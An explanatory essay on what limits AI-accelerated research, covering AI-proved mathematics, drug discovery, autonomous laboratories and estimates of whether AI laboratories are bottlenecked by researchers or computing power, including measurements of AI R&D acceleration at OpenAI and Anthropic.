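Mathematicians have a rule that a paper's authors should understand its argument, check it themselves and take responsibility for it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) observes that AI now produces arguments that the people prompting it cannot understand, check or take responsibility for. The advisory group behind the paper received more than 600 replies from mathematicians to a survey on what AI companies should do about this.

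Computers can do part of the checking. OpenAI supplied many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. This verification establishes that a proof is valid for the statement as written in Lean. A reader still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians were asking about, and work out what is new in the argument and where else it might apply. Someone also has to check the steps of the proofs that have no Lean version.

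If an expert needs one week to read a paper well enough to explain it to others, reading all 722 would take about 15 working years. The model needed a few hours for each result. The profession has thousands of members who could share the reading, but each paper may have only a dozen suitable readers, and they have their own papers to write. They also have little besides the proofs to work from. TechSpot reports that outsiders cannot use the model and that OpenAI released summaries of its reasoning for only ten results. AGMAI had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that others cannot use. OpenAI declined, saying that such tests help it develop better tools for scientists.

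AI can also write explanations, and better ones would shorten the reading. OpenAI has promised to improve the exposition and citations in future releases and to fund workshops on the major results. These measures may help a good deal, but mathematicians will still need some time to understand even the clearest explanation.

Universities could free more of that time by rewarding it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which records the advice of 32 mathematicians, recommends that departments change their incentives because the relative value of different kinds of work is shifting fast. It also calls for well-organised collections of results, formal libraries maintained by experts, and new kinds of publication, including exposition. If young mathematicians earn posts mainly by proving new theorems, few of them will choose to spend a year explaining a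 theorem that a machine has proved. The field has people who can do this work but does not yet reward them for it. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that some leading mathematicians have also founded an Association for Human Mathematics, so part of the profession may resist absorbing machine results at all.

### When an answer needs evidence

Nathan DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, asks what would limit science if AI did all computer-based work better and more cheaply than people. DeBardeleben expects four things to become scarce: choosing which questions to pursue, physical access to experiments, validating what the evidence supports, and the institutional authority to act on it.

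In an imaginary search for a heat-resistant material, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut these to 40. Researchers pick six to make, but the measuring instrument's schedule has room for only two, and ten times as many proposals would not change that. Someone then has to connect the measurements with calibration records and the history of each specimen before anyone can call a material a success. Finally, a project leader may have to choose between the candidate researchers would learn the most from and the one an urgent project needs.

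DeBardeleben raises the objection that selecting and validating are forms of reasoning, so capable AI should make them cheaper too. But reasoning cannot supply some inputs. No model can deduce a measurement that nobody has made, and only an institution can give permission or take the blame.

That answer is much more convincing about physical access and authority than about selection. If AI becomes good at choosing experiments, laboratories can make more discoveries with the same scarce instruments. Suppose one candidate in a hundred works. A laboratory that picks at random needs about 100 tests for each success. If AI can raise the odds to one in five, the laboratory needs about five, which increases discoveries as much as owning twenty times as many instruments would. A shortage of instruments therefore makes good choices more valuable, and does not by itself mean that AI adds little.

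It is uncertain whether AI makes that choice well. OpenAI (2026) lists choosing the most promising experiments among the bottlenecks that AI already helps with, but OpenAI sells AI. DeBardeleben cites a 2026 test in which models ranked scientific hypotheses. One automatic scoring method did better than asking a model for its opinion, but neither was reliable. The hypotheses came from published papers, so people had already screened them, and ranking unscreened machine proposals may be harder or easier. All 40 finalists could also rest on the same mistaken assumption, so DeBardeleben wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

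Authority is a different sort of limit, because an institution could grant more of it at any time. DeBardeleben argues against granting it freely, because a person who misuses authority can lose a career over it, while an AI agent faces no comparable consequence. This is a good reason to hold a named person responsible for each important decision, but not to require that person's approval for every step.

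The argument suits DeBardeleben's employer, Los Alamos, which owns rare instruments and secret data. But DeBardeleben admits that a laboratory has no special advantage in problems that need only public information and a computer, and expects AI to overtake its mathematicians and programmers first.

### Drug development

A new drug needs all four things on DeBardeleben's list. Researchers choose a protein to target and a compound that acts on it, then test the compound in cells and animals, and later in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety, phase II trials test for signs of benefit, and phase III trials test the benefit in many patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug.

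AI has clearly shortened early drug discovery. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took about 18 months to choose the target protein and the compound for rentosertib, its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company says early discovery usually takes two and a half to four years.

Insilico announced the compound in early 2021, and Xu, Ren and colleagues reported the results of the phase II trial in June 2025, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 people who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 who took the placebo. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the margins of error overlapped, so larger and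 longer trials are needed.

More than four years passed between choosing the compound and publishing the first sign that it might help. Each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks of that time. The rest was spent making the drug, running animal and safety tests, getting permission, finding patients and analysing the results. Better software could speed up some of these steps, such as writing applications. For others, more trial sites or a quicker regulator would help more than a more intelligent model. OpenAI concedes that turning the right idea into a treatment can take years.

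A made-up drug programme shows the difference between two ways AI might help. In this programme, discovery and animal tests take four years, trials and approval take eight, and one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market.

| | Years from idea to approval | Drugs tested in people for each approval |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 | 10 |
| AI cuts the early work to one year | 9 | 10 |
| AI also doubles the chance of success in trials | 9 | 5 |

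Faster discovery brings each drug to patients three years sooner, but the company still has to run trials on ten drugs to get one approved. Better selection lets the same hospitals and volunteers yield twice as many approved drugs. Because trials are the scarce input, better selection is likely to matter more in the long run.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I, well above the industry's usual rate, but only about 40% passed phase II, which is no better than usual. The study covered few drugs, and the models used to discover them are now old. But the pattern makes sense. Drugs often fail in phase I because of the properties of the molecule, which computers can predict fairly well, whereas they often fail in phase II because the protein they act on doesn't matter enough in the disease,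 and there may be no data to show that beforehand. If AI improves only phase I results, a company still has to run as many of the larger, later trials for each approved drug.

Better predictions about disease would change this, but they depend partly on measurements from patients. Cheap AI can get more out of existing records, and each new trial adds to them. The limit should therefore loosen over time, though it will not keep pace with the mathematics releases.

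AI may help sooner with existing drugs, because doctors already know something about their safety. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, has proposed new uses for such drugs and new proteins for drugs to target. In work published in 2026, human experts chose some of these proposals, and researchers tested them on cells or in other laboratory experiments.

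### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots can relieve the shortage of laboratory time where the work is routine. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California mixes and heats powders, examines the products with X-rays and chooses its next recipe without human help. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it made 41 of 58 computer-predicted materials in 17 days.

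Other chemists then examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials (Leeman and colleagues, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024). About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known substances. The predictions had assigned each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in the real products different elements probably shared positions at random. The robots worked quickly, but identifying what they had made was the weak step, because the automatic analysis could not reliably distinguish the two arrangements.

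This is DeBardeleben's validation problem in practice, though it is partly a problem of thinking. Experienced chemists found the errors in existing data, so a better model might have found them too. But where the X-ray pattern fits two structures equally well, even a perfect analyst would need another measurement.

DeBardeleben expects self-running laboratories to be most useful where researchers can standardise specimens, methods and instruments. Such a laboratory should also record failed experiments so that later systems do not repeat them. Standardisation helps much less in fields that depend on a rare event, a unique specimen or a large telescope. Even in routine chemistry, the gain from working round the clock is limited. A laboratory that never closes runs about four times as many hours as one with a 40-hour week, but its furnaces take just as long to heat. To gain more, it has to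 buy more furnaces or choose better experiments.

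## AI laboratories: short of researchers or of computing power?

Even with plenty of able researchers, an AI laboratory needs computing power to test their ideas. To find out whether an idea improves a model, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. These chips are separate from the ones that run finished systems for customers. AI laboratories are also using cheap AI labour in their own research, so they offer an early test of what limits a field once such labour is available.

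AI laboratories do not lack problems to work on. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the next week the number of chips assigned to such models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, and that work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips. If the company had run out of useful experiments, those chips would have stood idle. The replacement experiments may have been worth less, but researchers had them ready within days. The dispute is therefore about how much more a laboratory could discover with far more researchers but no more chips.

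### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Nobody above today's median | As in a leading laboratory | All world-class |
| Time to work | One week | One year | 50 years |
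| Computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly faster, has to explain the difference.

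Large groups tend to duplicate work, so they give SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff. On their assumptions, each of these changes in headcount alters the effective amount of labour about threefold.

One possible explanation for a difference is that today's laboratories have roughly balanced people and chips. In the same way, a wheat farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that laboratories are balanced like this. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, and additional chips remained useful throughout. Laboratories also cannot buy much faster or much better researchers at any price, so they may have far less talent than they could use. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who have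 our chips but think a fiftieth as fast. The aliens could argue just as well that faster researchers would hardly help them, but they would be wrong, because human laboratories get much more done with the same chips.

The alien example shows that present conditions need not be special, but not how much room for improvement is left. Critics have a stronger objection, which is that laboratories adapt to the resources they have. SlowCorp would have 500 million chips for its one week, or 625,000 for each researcher, and nobody now knows how to work like that. If the industry had always had so many chips and so few people, it would have automated its experiments years ago and learned to train large models in a day. A company that suddenly loses its researchers suffers partly because its methods no longer fit, so the damage overstates how much researchers matter in the long run. AutomatedCorp's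 methods would not fit at first either, though its staff would have 50 years to invent better ones.

Large experiments also take time, however fast the researchers think. At the real company that AutomatedCorp represents, a three-month training run would still take three months, equivalent to more than twelve years for its AI researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore the extra time that the story gives AutomatedCorp's computers, but a reader who pictures 50 years of research may find that difficult. The AI researchers could run small tests and work on theory while they wait, but if each large run depends on the result of the last, they can complete only four a year.

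### How far thinking can replace chips

The dispute turns on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between researchers and chips. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%. Researchers and chips are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (A σ of 0.5 is the same as a θ of −1 in the general models of research.)

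Let L be the amount of research labour and C the amount of computing power, both starting at 1 and equally important. The amount of research is then:

Research = [½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows what happens when labour changes and computing power does not.

| σ | A tenth of the labour | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
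| 1 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

When σ is 1, a tenth of the labour cuts research to about a third, and ten times the labour roughly triples it. When σ is 0.5, a tenth of the labour cuts research by a factor of 5.5, while ten times the labour multiplies it by only 1.8. So someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would gain little. Comparing these imaginary companies can help people work out what they believe about σ, but testing those beliefs requires evidence from real laboratories.

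### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, yet took a growing share of the laboratories' spending. When buyers spend a larger share of their budget on something that has become cheaper, they must be using much more of it in place of other things. This reasoning gave a σ of 2.58, at which a large increase in AI researchers could greatly speed up progress.

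The answer reverses if research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run near the size of the largest models. Suppose a laboratory's final training run takes 1 million chip-hours and it has 3 million for research, enough for three full-size experiments. If both figures grow 100-fold, the laboratory can still run only three.

Seen this way, experiments became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, so they evidently cannot do without them. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. This version also weakens Greenblatt and Lifland's point about ten-million-fold growth in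 computing, since the number of full-size experiments may hardly have changed.

Whether AI laboratories are short of researchers or of computing power depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, or harm them. Researchers probably could not have learned how to train models to use tools or reason at length by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to do either. But laboratories still use several designs that researchers first tested on budgets that would be tiny today. A laboratory could also build smaller models and run many more experiments near that size, but it would give up some of the benefits of scale.

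Better thinking could make small experiments more informative. If researchers can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from a test a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. AI that designed or interpreted such tests better than people do would in effect give laboratories more experiments from the same computing power. AI can also save computing power directly. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose improvements cut a language model's training time by 1%.

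Neither estimate is very reliable. Together they use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. By another estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same from year to year, but outsiders do not know whether it did.

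Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's co-authors.

### When the acceleration would sustain itself

AI research differs from drug development in that its product can do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps getting faster without any more people or chips. Full automation doesn't guarantee it, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, exceed 1:

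Return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Better algorithms let a laboratory train an equally capable model with less computing power. According to the estimates the paper uses, this algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and so have the people and chips devoted to research. The return to research is therefore about 1, which means research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace.

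A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI models. If an AI that is 4.5 points better doubles the laboratory's research effort, that is enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency. For this to happen, each point must add roughly 15% to research effort. If each point adds more, progress accelerates by itself.

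Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models to see how close laboratories are to AI progress that sustains its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when it was doubtful that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a compound gain of 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The paper concludes that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the effect of each point was probably growing.

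This comparison is less certain than it looks, and the error could go either way. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average gain per point. Recent gains may also have been larger than that average. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those added 19%. But people are only one input to research, and if they account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

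Shortages can also weaken the loop after it has started. The limit may be the people who choose experiments, if AI cannot judge which are worth running, or computing power, if there are too few chips to run all the good ones. Data can also be a limit, since a model may need examples or feedback that nobody has collected, and a better training method may not make up for their absence. AI might help create such data, for instance by designing exercises for other models. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth in spurts, in which AI rapidly improves whatever it is good at and progress then slows until the rest catches up.

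A laboratory may also need bigger training runs to benefit from better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study that reconstructed a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of model size. If training runs stopped growing, future discoveries might help much less. But researchers may have found ideas that suit large models because they expected to build them, and they might look for different ideas if the supply of chips stopped growing.

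Tadepalli also accounts for the chips needed to run AI systems that do research. These systems can improve by doing a larger share of research tasks or by doing more work per chip, and a self-sustaining acceleration needs both. If they do more work per chip but take on no new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. If they take on new tasks without doing more work per chip, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work.

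Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns must exceed 1 for the acceleration to happen. The return is 3.45 for the share of tasks but only 1.07 for work per chip. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 random combinations of plausible figures, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of the acceleration. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so a laboratory could meet both conditions and still run short of chips. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp would use a fifth of its computing power to run its AI researchers. Unlike human researchers, cheap AI researchers would therefore use scarce computing power that experiments also need.

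A laboratory can also overcome a shortage by using the revenue from better models to buy more chips and data. This loop is slower than the one inside the laboratory, because it depends on customers, factories and power stations.

### What the laboratories have measured

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and those in the top tenth more than $7,000. The higher figure is well above most researchers' pay, though OpenAI's own cost is lower than the customer price.

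These figures measure how long agents ran, and an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's. Researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People were still choosing the work, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI links this to the use of agents but notes that its computing power had grown significantly too. More chips would let each researcher run more experiments even without agents, so the record shows only that neither researchers nor chips were scarce enough to stop the number of experiments from growing.

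Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

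Some of its tests compare AI with people directly. In one, Mythos Preview sped up a program that trains a small model by a factor of about 52. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to speed it up by a factor of four. In another test, AI agents worked on an open question in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the question and decided how to score the answers, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Results from small experiments may not hold for larger models, and more agents would not have solved that problem without larger tests.

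Anthropic writes that "large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources". The sceptics of 2019 said much the same and concluded that more minds would not help. Anthropic instead concludes that AI can do most of the work if most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Both can be right for a while, because cheap labour lets a laboratory use its tools better until it is using them fully.

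Staff estimates are the weakest of these measurements. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, the way it framed the questions and people's poor record at judging such effects. In METR's own survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question (METR, 2026).

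Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would not show how much faster the whole laboratory progresses, and much of the disagreement about AI laboratories is over how to convert one into the other. Anthropic estimated that for its overall progress to double, AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it did at the time. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes this to mean researchers working about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times as fast would be enough. If progress rises by a constant percentage for each 1% rise in researchers' speed, researchers working four times as fast would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's assumption and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

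### An outside estimate of progress

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

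The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

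AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI could do little research. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason before they answer. Most of that speed-up falls within METR's comparison period, so it cannot explain the later acceleration, but another new training method might. METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Chips for experiments are a separate input, however, and a laboratory with more of them can also learn faster.

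In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of overall progress that could plausibly be due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already met it. The margin of error is too wide to tell whether the true figure is above or below 2.

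The acceleration is good evidence that AI laboratories were short of research labour. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but we can infer little from its estimate about what would happen with a hundred times as much labour. Suppose AI has raised the amount of research labour at Anthropic fourfold, which is probably too generous. In the earlier table, a fourfold rise gives 2.3 times as much research if σ is 2.58, 2 times if it is 1, and 1.6 times if it is 0.5. METR's interval includes all three values and excludes only a σ of zero. With a hundredfold rise, the same values give 35 times, 10 times and just under 2 times as much research. At this stage, it can therefore be hard to distinguish a laboratory that is about to run short of chips from one that is about to speed up enormously.

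A laboratory could find out sooner by experiment whether it is short of researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress, or at least asking managers how much they would gain from twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Such a trial would once have meant moving hundreds of people between teams. With AI agents as the extra labour, a laboratory can change a team's size in minutes, and the main cost is the chips.
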